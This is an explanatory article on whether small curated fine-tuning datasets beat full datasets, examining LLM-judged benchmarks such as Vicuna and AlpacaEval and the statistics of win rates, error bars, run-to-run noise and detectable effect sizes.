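# Small LLM-judged benchmarks and the claim that curated data beats the full dataset: how reliable is the evidence?

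## Claims that a small curated dataset beats the full one, and how they are tested

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word across a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples that show how an assistant should respond. Since 2023, many papers have argued that most of the fine-tuning data is useless or even harmful, and that a model trained on only the best tenth or hundredth of it performs better than one trained on all of it.

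The data-efficiency claim is that a model trained on a selected subset of a dataset (the selected-data model) matches or beats the same model trained on the full dataset (the full-data model). Researchers usually test this by giving both models the same questions, typically between 80 and 805, and having a third language model, the LLM judge, score the answers.

### Instruction tuning and preference tuning

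Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of an instruction and a response so that, given the instruction, it assigns a higher probability to each successive word of the response. Most of these papers use Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 such pairs from Stanford University. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the responses, which made the dataset cheap to produce but left many mistakes in it.

Preference tuning uses an instruction with two responses, one of which a human or a model has marked as better. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict such preferences and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, which needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning. For an instruction $x$ with better response $y_w$ and worse response $y_l$,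 DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability under a reference model, normally the same model before preference tuning. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect, and the function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the better response, relative to the reference model, more than that of the worse one.

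### How researchers choose the subset

Early work on instruction tuning mostly built larger datasets. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes that picking good examples by hand is expensive and introduces the picker's biases. Nearly all recent selection methods are therefore automatic.

The most obvious approach is to have a stronger model grade the data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every Alpaca response from 0 to 5 and kept those that scored at least 4.5. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, found that ChatGPT gives most examples similar grades when it sees them one at a time. They had it rewrite 2,000 seed examples into successively harder and better versions and rank those versions side by side, then trained a small model to reproduce the scores across a large pool.

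Other methods measure each example's difficulty with the model that is about to be trained. The best known score, IFD (instruction-following difficulty), compares how well the model predicts a response with and without the instruction. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) interprets a high value as a sign that the instruction helped little, perhaps because it was ambiguous. For preference data, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use the bracketed quantity in the DPO formula, times $\beta$, as computed by a model that has already been through preference tuning. They keep the pairs with the smallest gap between the two responses, arguing that a pair with a large positive gap produces almost no gradient and so teaches the model almost nothing. They rank by signed value, so pairs where the scoring model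 favours the response labelled worse come first, and some of those are presumably mislabelled.

A third family of methods selects for variety and skips any example too similar to one already in the subset. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measures variety with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. The method adds examples that activate features the subset does not yet cover.

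Gradient methods estimate an example's effect on training more directly. They check whether the example would move the model's weights in the same direction as a set of validation examples would (*Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, 2025). This takes a lot of computation. *RICO* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) approximates this effect without gradients. It puts a candidate example into the prompt and measures how much better the model then predicts the responses in a separate set of 1,020 examples, compared with random text of the same length.

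Finally, one can simply take the 1,000 longest responses. Yang, Nie and colleagues call this a simple but tough-to-beat baseline, and they found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and the number of features it activates. (LLM judges tend to favour long answers, so the success of this method has a less flattering explanation too.)

### From LIMA to the papers of 2026

The claim goes back to Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, plus 200 they wrote themselves. Crowd workers then compared its answers on 300 prompts with those of five other models, including the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The workers tended to prefer LIMA's answers to the Alpaca model's, and GPT-4 as judge showed much the same pattern. Zhou, Liu and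 colleagues explained this with what they called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to use.

LIMA's 1,000 examples were never part of Alpaca, though the paper is often cited as proof that a subset can beat the full dataset. Its comparison with Alpaca changed both the source and the amount of data, so it is better evidence for "good data beats bad data" than for "less is more". A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating quality. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 2,000 filtered and 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange examples, and ChatGPT graded the filtered version half a point higher on a scale of 1 to 6. They sampled five answers per prompt and reported 95% confidence intervals.

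A few months later, AlpaGasus claimed that a curated subset beat the full dataset it came from. Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT's grades to select 9,229 of the 52,002 Alpaca examples (17.75%). They then trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the subset and on the full dataset, using the same training script and settings. With GPT-4 as judge, the subset models won on all four test sets at both sizes. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 14 minutes on the subset and 80 on the full dataset. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts, and by majority verdict the subset model won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge, the full-data models scored higher at both sizes (40.86 against 38.78 at 7 billion parameters).

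DEITA, which Liu and colleagues introduced at the end of 2023, selects training examples by grading their complexity and quality and filtering for variety. They used it to pick 6,000 examples from a pool of about 300,000. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on these scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, a benchmark on which GPT-4 grades each answer, while the same model trained on 6,000 random examples scored 5.84. Liu and colleagues also reported that 3,000 selected examples gave results comparable to the whole pool, which is the only direct comparison with the full pool in the main results. Most of the other comparisons are with models that other teams trained on different data, and the results are mixed. Vicuna, trained on 125,000 examples, scored slightly lower than DEITA on MT-Bench (6.39) but clearly higher on AlpacaEval (82.11% against 77.08%).

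Newer papers report similar wins with less data. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports that training on 520 examples, 1% of Alpaca, beat training on all of it. RICO (Yang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports a gain of 5.42 percentage points with 15% of Alpaca, averaged over 12 benchmarks, most of which involve no judge. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) selects 10% of a version of Alpaca with GPT-4's responses and reports an advantage over the full data of 21.5% for one base model and 26.1% for another. *Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) uses the smallest subset, 100 examples from Alpaca, or fewer than one in 500. Training on these beat training on the full dataset by 1.59 points on a combined score (the harmonic mean of a judged win rate and a set of conventional benchmarks), but the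 full-data model scored higher on the conventional benchmarks alone.

The claim looks weaker for preference data. Qi and colleagues selected 10% of the pairs in each of four datasets and used AlpacaEval to compare training on those pairs with training on the full set. The selected pairs beat the full set by 2.43 points on one dataset and by 1.11 on another, and came within 0.1 points of it on the other two. On the dataset with the largest gain, a random 10% also beat the full set, by 1.47 points.

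These experiments are small by industrial standards. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers usually test selection methods on roughly 10,000 examples drawn from pools of 100,000 to 200,000, while developers of widely used models often train on hundreds of thousands or millions.

### One test from start to finish

Jiang and colleagues report raw counts, so their tests can be followed step by step. The smallest test compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, one trained on 1% of Alpaca and the other on all of it, using the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark.

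To choose the subset, the team first finds the most similar other example for each of the 52,002 examples, then measures how well the model predicts the response with and without that neighbour in the prompt. The 520 examples where the neighbour helped least, or did the most harm, become the training set. Chance has little effect on this selection, since the same calculation on the same model should return the same list. The choice of subset size matters more. The team tried six fractions between 1% and 25%, and the best was 10% in one setting, 15% in another and 20% in a third. Reporting the best of six results makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the top result is partly due to luck.

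Careful papers add a control model trained on a random subset of the same size, and its score depends partly on which examples are drawn. Liu and colleagues report two MT-Bench scores for 6,000 random examples from the weaker of their two pools, 4.93 in one table and 4.34 in another. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but the 0.59-point gap is about as large as DEITA's advantage over random data.

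Next the team trains two models. Both start from the same pre-trained weights, but the software shuffles the examples at random, and a different shuffle produces a somewhat different model. Jiang and colleagues ran every experiment three times, which is better than once, but their results tables give only the averages, so readers cannot see how much the runs varied. Two models trained with the same settings can also get very different amounts of training. With the RICO paper's settings (batches of 128 examples, three passes through the data), training on 520 examples updates the model's weights about a dozen times, while training on the full Alpaca dataset updates them about 1,200 times. Yang and colleagues at Meta instead made 15 passes through their subsets of 1,000 and 3,000 examples, and three through the full data.

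Each model then answers the 80 questions. If the software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' LIMA study, a second attempt would produce different answers. Always picking the most probable word removes this randomness.

GPT-4 then compares the answers, usually by the procedure Chen and colleagues set out. It scores both answers to each question from 1 to 10, then scores them again in reverse order because judges tend to favour one position. Two wins, or a win and a draw, count as a win, while one win and one loss count as a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is stricter and requires an answer to win in both orders, so two papers could report different counts from the same verdicts. The judge also adds some randomness because it may give a different score when asked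 again.

The result was 39 wins, 16 ties and 25 losses for the model trained on 520 examples. Papers on data selection usually condense this into a winning score:

$$\text{winning score} = 1 + \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{items}} = 1 + \frac{39 - 25}{80} = 1.175$$

An item is one test question, and a score of 1.00 means no difference. If seven of the 39 wins had been losses, the score would have been 1.00. The 80 questions are also a sample of all the questions someone might have asked, so a different 80 would have given a different score even with the same two models and a perfectly consistent judge. How much that matters depends on the standard error, which the next section calculates.

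Jiang and colleagues used five test sets. Their counts add up to 448 wins, 285 ties and 297 losses over 1,030 questions, for a winning score of 1.147. (The paper gives 1.140, and averaging over repeated runs may account for the difference.)

### The benchmarks and what their numbers mean

The table lists the judged benchmarks that appear most often. Data-selection papers use five of them (Vicuna, Koala, WizardLM, Self-Instruct and LIMA) for head-to-head comparisons. The table shows how those papers use the five, which sometimes differs from how their creators used them.

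| Benchmark | Items | How the judge scores | Comparison answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 80 | Scores both answers from 1 to 10 in both orders, giving a win, tie or loss | Full-data model |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | Usually grades one answer at a time, up to 10 | None when grading |
| Koala | 180 | As Vicuna | Full-data model |
| WizardLM | 218 | As Vicuna | Full-data model |
| Self-Instruct | 252 | As Vicuna | Full-data model |
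| LIMA | 300 | As Vicuna (originally: better, worse or neither) | Full-data model (originally five other models) |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | Probability that the judge prefers the model's answer | GPT-4 Turbo in version 2.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Compares two answers | GPT-4-0314 in version 0.1 |
| WildBench | 1,024 | Compares two answers on a five-step scale, or grades one | Three fixed models when comparing |

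The win rate is the share of items on which the judge prefers a model's answer to the comparison answer, with each tie counted as half a win. For the Vicuna example that is (39 + 8) / 80, or 58.75%. The winning score is always twice the win rate, so 1.175 and 58.75% are the same result. A reader may mistake 1.175 for a 17.5% improvement, when the selected-data model is 8.75 percentage points above an even split. Jiang and colleagues also label their winning scores "win rate", which can confuse the two measures.

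On AlpacaEval the judge states a probability for each item instead of a verdict, and the win rate is the average probability over the 805 items. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added a correction for the judge's taste for length. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference on each item from three terms:

$$\text{logistic}\left((\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\text{difference in length}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

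The first term is the general strength of the model $m$ relative to the comparison model $b$. The second is the effect of length, and the third is how the two models differ on harder and easier instructions, where $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all items with the length term set to zero, not a count of verdicts. It estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

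The answer a model's output is compared with matters as much as the formula. On Vicuna or Koala, the selected-data model is compared directly with the full-data model. On AlpacaEval, both are compared with GPT-4 Turbo, and the claim depends on the difference between two fairly low win rates, such as 20.56% against 18.13% in Qi and colleagues' best result. DEITA's scores of around 80% come from an earlier version of AlpacaEval with a weaker comparison model, so they are not comparable with current scores.

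Arena-Hard has the same problem. It compares a model's answers with GPT-4's on 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous models (*Replacing Judges with Juries*, 2024). *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) still uses GPT-4-0314 for the comparison answers, but there is now a version 2.0, and researchers have also changed judges. *LSC-DPO* (2026) shows how such changes can affect results. It took models from an earlier study of preference tuning and scored them again on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge. On both versions of the benchmark, every preference-tuned model scored lower than the model before preference tuning, although the tuning had appeared to help on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

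### The case for the claim

The argument for curation is roughly that large instruction datasets are repetitive and contain wrong answers, which models learn to give. Jiang and colleagues found that the Alpaca examples at the bottom of their ranking were typically trivial jobs, such as fixing punctuation, that sit close together in the dataset. If pre-training has already supplied the knowledge, as Zhou and colleagues hold, thousands more such examples can add little and may do harm. Performance should therefore rise as one adds selected data and fall once the poor examples come in. Liu and colleagues saw that pattern on MT-Bench, and in the RICO paper Yang and colleagues found a peak at 15% of Alpaca.

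Jiang and colleagues also report the gain for LLaMA, LLaMA2 and the newer Qwen2.5, at every fraction of the data they tried. They tested LLaMA2 and Qwen2.5 at two sizes, 7 billion parameters and 13 or 14 billion. Models trained on random subsets always lost to the full-data model, so using less data was not enough by itself. Together with the human judgments of AlpaGasus, these results make the gain hard to dismiss as a single chance result.

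These comparisons provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would, because they reuse the same five test sets and the same judge. Jiang and colleagues also compared every Alpaca subset they tested on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with the same model, the official Alpaca model. If that model happened to be weak, all of those subsets would look good. Results for the random controls also disagree between papers. In the RICO paper, a random 15% of Alpaca beat the full dataset by 2.57 points on the 12-benchmark average, nearly half of the 5.42 points that the selected 15% gained.

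The gain also seems to depend on whether an LLM or a program scores the answers. RICO's 12 benchmarks include AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, and IFEval, which uses simple programs to check whether an answer obeyed its instructions (for example, to mention a keyword at least three times). For LLaMA2, training on the selected 1% instead of all of Alpaca raised the AlpacaEval score from 21.76 to 30.35 but cut the IFEval score from 15.48 to 5.25. At the fractions used in RICO's head-to-head contests, all three base models did better on AlpacaEval with selected data, but only one did better on IFEval. Yang and colleagues at Meta, with a different method and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2, found that full Alpaca beat every subset of 1,000 to 5,000 examples on IFEval. On the strictest measure, the closest subset scored 30.31%, against 36.23% for full Alpaca.

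## What a few hundred test questions can and cannot show

In the Vicuna test described above, the model trained on 1% of Alpaca had 39 wins, 16 ties and 25 losses. To estimate how much this result depends on the choice of questions, we can treat them as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. The benchmark result then estimates the result on the whole pool, which is what researchers want to know. Miller (2024) works out this approach for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and most of the formulas below follow that paper.

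The questions in these benchmarks are not a random sample, so the calculations are probably somewhat optimistic. The choice of questions is a source of error because data-efficiency claims are about following instructions in general, not just about doing better on these 80 questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts the objection that the questions are the whole test, and so add no such error, where the specific questions are what matters, as in a driving test with a published question list.

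### The standard error of a win rate

The win rate is an average of item scores: 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. If $w$, $t$ and $l$ are the shares of wins, ties and losses, the variance of a single item's score is

$$\text{Var}(s) = \frac{(1 - t) - (w - l)^2}{4}$$

Averaging $N$ independent items divides the variance by $N$, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{N}}$$

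For the Vicuna test, $t$ is 0.20 and $w - l$ is 0.175, so the variance is 0.192 and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.192/80} = 0.049$, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Around the observed win rate of 58.75%, it runs from 49.1% to 68.4%. On the winning-score scale everything doubles, giving 1.175 with an interval from 0.98 to 1.37. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. (If one drops the ties and asks how often a fair coin would split 64 tosses at least as unevenly as 39 to 25, the answer is about 10%.)

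The result on all five test sets is much stronger. Over their 1,030 questions, the win rate is 57.3%, with a standard error of 1.3 points and an interval from 54.8% to 59.9%. The choice of questions can't plausibly explain a win rate this far above 50%. Other sources of error still could, since this calculation takes the two trained models and the judge as given.

### Why pairing helps

A head-to-head contest is already a paired comparison, because each verdict compares two answers to the same question. On AlpacaEval, or when GPT-4 grades answers one at a time on MT-Bench, each model gets its own score and the researcher subtracts one average from the other. If models A and B had answered unrelated sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

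$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

When both answer the same questions, it is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across items. One gets the same number by subtracting B's score from A's on every item, taking the standard deviation of those differences and dividing by $\sqrt{N}$.

Two models' scores on the same questions are usually positively correlated because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Suppose one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's. The second student may simply have had an easier exam. If both had taken the same exam, its difficulty couldn't explain the 10-point gap, so the gap would be stronger evidence that the second student is better.

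If two models each have a win rate of about 20% on AlpacaEval's 805 items, each rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The true figure is somewhat lower because AlpacaEval's judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts. Without pairing the models' results by item, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points, so a gap must reach 3.9 points to be significant at the 5% level. With pairing, the threshold falls to 2.8 points if the correlation between the models' results is 0.5, and to 1.7 if it is 0.8. The largest gain that Qi and colleagues reported from selecting preference data was 2.43 points. A gain of that size on plain win rates would be significant only if the correlation were above about 0.6. Length-controlled win rates come from a regression and need a separate calculation.

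Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores. All the benchmarks in the comparison had right and wrong answers, so the figure may not apply to LLM-judged ones.

Randomness in the answers also limits the correlation, because each model's randomness is independent of the other's. Averaging several answers per question reduces this randomness and so makes pairing more effective. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the difference between a typical pair of models must be 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging. The threshold is 8 points with either one alone and between 2 and 4 with both.

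Calculating the paired standard error requires item-level scores for both models. A reader who has only the two averages from a results table has to use the unpaired standard error, which is usually too large.

### The two turns of an MT-Bench question

With two turns per question, MT-Bench yields 160 grades. It is tempting to set $N$ to 160, but the grades come in pairs. The second turn follows up on the first, and a model that misunderstood the opening request will often do badly on the follow-up too. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two models on a single turn, and $\rho$ is the correlation of that difference between the first and second turns, then

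$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{160}}\sqrt{1 + \rho}$$

If the grades for a question's two turns are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), the benchmark has 160 independent items. If $\rho = 1$, the second turn adds no information and there are only 80. At $\rho = 0.5$, the benchmark is equivalent to about 107 independent items. The simplest remedy is to average the two grades for each question and calculate with 80 items, which is correct whatever the correlation.

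Miller gives a general formula for the standard error when questions come in groups and applies it to three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. MT-Bench's questions come in pairs, so its correct standard error can be at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the naive one, but that is still enough to make an insignificant result look significant.

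Suppose the difference between two models' grades on each question has a standard deviation of 2 points across questions. Papers rarely report this figure, so 2 is an assumption. With 80 questions, the standard error is $2/\sqrt{80} \approx 0.22$, and a gap must reach about 0.44 to be significant. DEITA's 0.62-point lead over random data would be significant, but its 0.07-point lead over Vicuna would be far too small.

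### Noise that extra questions do not remove

The standard errors so far cover the choice of questions and whatever randomness happened to enter the answers and verdicts. They leave out the training. For a measured difference $\hat{D}$ between a selected-data model and a full-data model, the whole variance is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\hat{D}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{N \times K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}$$

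Here $N$ is the number of questions, $K$ is the number of times each question is answered and judged, and $R$ is the number of training runs per model. Item noise, $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$, measures how much the models' relative performance varies from question to question. Answer sampling and judge noise make the outcome on a single question vary between attempts. Run-to-run variance, $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$, is the variance that training both models with new random seeds adds to the difference between them.

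Adding questions reduces the item, answer and judge terms, while repeating the same questions reduces only the last two. Miller gives an example in which scores are 0 or 1 and the chance of a correct answer is distributed uniformly from 0 to 1 across questions. The item variance is then 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

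Miller advises against trying to save money by having the model always pick the most probable word, which makes its answers repeatable. In the same example, a model that used to get a question right 60% of the time now always gets it right, and one that got it right 40% of the time now always gets it wrong. The answer noise disappears, but item noise triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total noise is unchanged. The researcher can also no longer reduce the noise by averaging repeated answers to the same question.

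The last term, which comes from the training seed, contains no $N$, so adding questions does not reduce it. Wang explains in an appendix that the randomness in sampling an answer acts separately on each question and averages out over many questions, whereas a training seed changes the model that answers all of them. If one run produces a model that writes slightly longer answers, it will do so throughout the benchmark, and a judge biased towards length will favour it throughout.

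Suppose that retraining shifts each model's score with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two models then has a run-to-run standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = 1.4$ points, whether the benchmark has 80 questions or 80,000. Only more training runs reduce it. (The real size of this variation is an empirical matter that a later section takes up.)

With enough questions, almost any two models will differ significantly, even two trained on the same data in a different order. Wang found that on one question-answering benchmark, NQ, pairs of models that differed only in training seed were significantly different more often than would be expected by chance. Such a result is correct about those two models, but the data-efficiency claim is about datasets, and another pair of training runs might give the opposite result.

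In Jiang and colleagues' Alpaca tests with the original LLaMA, averaging three runs cuts this variance to a third for the models trained on selected data, but not for the single official Alpaca model they were all compared against.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes a similar argument about the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. Messing's formula has no term for training runs, but its terms for prompts and judges do not shrink as items are added. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for another 17%. Asking one judge repeatedly reduces neither source of variance. Messing's simulations also show that ordinary 95% intervals contain the true value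 less often as the number of items grows, because the intervals shrink while the noise they omit does not. AlpacaEval's published interval reflects only the sampling of items.

Which sources of variation matter depends partly on the question. A researcher who cares only about GPT-4's verdicts can treat the judge as fixed. Treating the training run as fixed is harder to justify, because anyone who uses a data-selection method will get a different run.

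### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

Before running a test, researchers can calculate how large a true difference it would reliably detect. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the 5% level.

A tie rate of 36% in a head-to-head contest would be between the 28% in Jiang and colleagues' combined results and the 40% that human raters gave in the AlpaGasus study. At that rate, if the models are about equally good, the formula above gives a variance of $(1 - 0.36)/4 = 0.16$ per item, so the standard deviation is 0.4 and the standard error is $0.4/\sqrt{N}$.

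To be significant, the observed win rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true win rate were exactly at that threshold, random error would push the observed one below it half the time. For an 80% chance of clearing it, the true win rate must be another 0.84 standard errors further out, since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

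$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{N}} = \frac{1.12}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 80 items, the required margin above 50% is $1.12/8.94 = 0.125$, so the selected-data model needs a true win rate of about 62.5%. The variance falls slightly as the gap between the models grows, and allowing for that would lower the required win rate by up to half a percentage point.

The table gives results for benchmarks the size of Vicuna, WizardLM and AlpacaEval, and for a hypothetical benchmark of 10,000 questions. The last two columns add run-to-run noise of 1 point per model, assuming each model is trained once.

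| Items | Standard error (points) | Detectable win rate, no run noise | Detectable win rate with run noise | False positives if the analyst ignores run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4.5 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 6% |
| 218 | 2.7 | 57.6% | 58.6% | 8% |
| 805 | 1.4 | 53.9% | 55.6% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 51.1% | 54.1% | 59% |

At 80 items the training run hardly matters, because the choice of questions swamps it. At 805 items the two contribute equally. At 10,000 items almost all the remaining error comes from training, and an analyst who ignores it will declare one of two equally good datasets the winner more often than not. (The 805-item row assumes a head-to-head contest. On AlpacaEval as normally run, the detectable difference depends on the correlation discussed above.)

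The same formula can be solved for the number of questions needed. Detecting a true win rate of 52% takes about 3,140 questions if there is no run-to-run noise. With the 1-point noise assumed in the table, no number of questions is enough with only one run of each model, and the researcher would need at least four runs of each.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, based on a calculation that detecting a 3-point difference between two models requires 969. This calculation seems to contain a slip. It uses a variance of 1/9 for the paired difference, but the stated assumptions (scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, which would reduce the requirement to 727. Among the judged benchmarks listed earlier, only AlpacaEval and WildBench have at least 727 questions.

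A statistically insignificant difference on 80 questions is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal. This matters when a paper reports that a subset "matches" the full dataset. A model trained on selected data with a true win rate of 45% against the full-data model is worse, yet on 80 questions it would come out significantly worse only about one time in five.

### How to calculate the interval

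The intervals above rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of a large enough sample is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many benchmarks are too small for this approximation.

They tested the claim on simulated data, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 sets of results at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Then they counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, normal intervals with a stated level of 95% contained it 92.5% of the time. Intervals for the difference between two models on the same questions also fell short of their stated level on small samples.

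They recommend Bayesian intervals instead. For a single model that gets $S$ of $N$ questions right, the calculation starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. This gives a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + S$ and $1 + N - S$, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. The paired version also estimates how strongly the two models' results are correlated. In the simulations, these intervals had close to the right coverage at every size. For a single model, the Wilson interval, an older non-Bayesian formula, did about as well.

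In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a wider set of simulations for the software package evalstats. The simulated data included right-or-wrong results, continuous scores and grades from 1 to 5, with some deliberately difficult cases, such as pairs of models where nearly all the disagreements favour one model. Arawjo also drew small samples from large real benchmarks and treated the result on the full benchmark as the truth. Paired comparisons used 300 simulated experiments per setting.

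The main warning concerns the bootstrap, which many researchers use because it needs no formula. It draws questions from the benchmark at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The table shows how often three kinds of 95% interval contain the true difference between two models on right-or-wrong questions (their coverage). Bonett–Price, which Arawjo recommends for such data, is an adjusted version of the normal-approximation formula.

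| Method | Data | 15 items | 50 items | 80 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Simulated | 62.9% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| Bootstrap | Real | 83.0% | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Bayesian paired | Simulated | 98.6% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Bayesian paired | Real | 97.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Bonett–Price | Simulated | 99.2% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Bonett–Price | Real | 98.2% | 96.9% | 96.5% | 96.8% |

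Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The figures support this for very small tests, but on real data the shortfall in coverage disappears by 80 items. Extreme cases in the simulated data therefore probably account for much of the shortfall. For simulated grades from 1 to 5, the bootstrap's coverage at 80 items was 94.4%.

Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about larger samples, reporting that their Bayesian paired method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. The table stops before that point, but in the same simulations, the false positive rate of a Bayesian test for right-or-wrong data rose from 2.1% at 20 items to 6.4% at 75 and 9.4% at 100. A likely cause is that the method draws 10,000 guesses at the models' true accuracies and weights each one by how well it fits the results. With more data, fewer guesses fit, so the interval depends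 on a handful of them. More guesses or a better sampling scheme should fix this, so it is a weakness of the implementation more than of Bayesian statistics.

The dispute matters less for data-efficiency claims, because the normal formula fails worst when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, and head-to-head win rates between similar models are near 50%. With a true win rate of 50%, 80 items and no ties, the normal interval has a calculated coverage of 94.3%. Neither paper simulated verdicts with wins, ties and losses. The closest case is probably Arawjo's 1-to-5 grades, where an ordinary t-interval, which is almost the same as the normal one at this size, had a coverage of 95.1% at 80 items. Leaving out the uncertainty from the training run or the judge is a much bigger mistake than choosing the wrong interval.

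### Why significant results from small tests are too large

A small test can give a significant result only when the estimated effect is large, so the significant estimates are mostly those that chance has inflated. A significant result in a small test is therefore not good evidence that the true effect is large.

Suppose the model trained on selected data has a true win rate of 54%, a modest advantage of 4 points over an even 50%. With 80 items and 36% ties, the standard error is 4.5 points, so only an observed win rate of 58.8% or more counts as significantly better. That is an advantage of 8.8 points, more than double the true one. About 14% of such experiments would reach this threshold, and their average win rate would be about 61%. A reader who saw only those experiments would estimate the advantage at about 11 points instead of 4.

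With 805 items, the same 54% would give a significant result about 81% of the time, and the average significant estimate would be 54.5%. The exaggeration nearly disappears because most experiments succeed, so selecting the successful ones changes little. (Both calculations leave out run-to-run noise, which would increase the exaggeration.)

If journals and authors prefer significant results, published effects will be too large on average, even when every individual experiment was done properly. A replication with the same number of questions will therefore usually find a smaller effect, and often no significant effect, even if the original claim was true.

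### Reporting the best of many results

Data-selection papers typically test several scoring rules, subset sizes, base models and test sets. Training also usually saves several checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages).

Jiang and colleagues tried six subset sizes, so their best result may be partly luck. If six independent results have the same true value, the highest is on average 1.27 standard errors above it. That is 5.7 points of win rate on an 80-item benchmark with 36% ties, and 1.8 points on 805 items. Real subsets are compared with the same full-data model on the same test questions, so their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the figures fall to 4.0 and 1.3 points.

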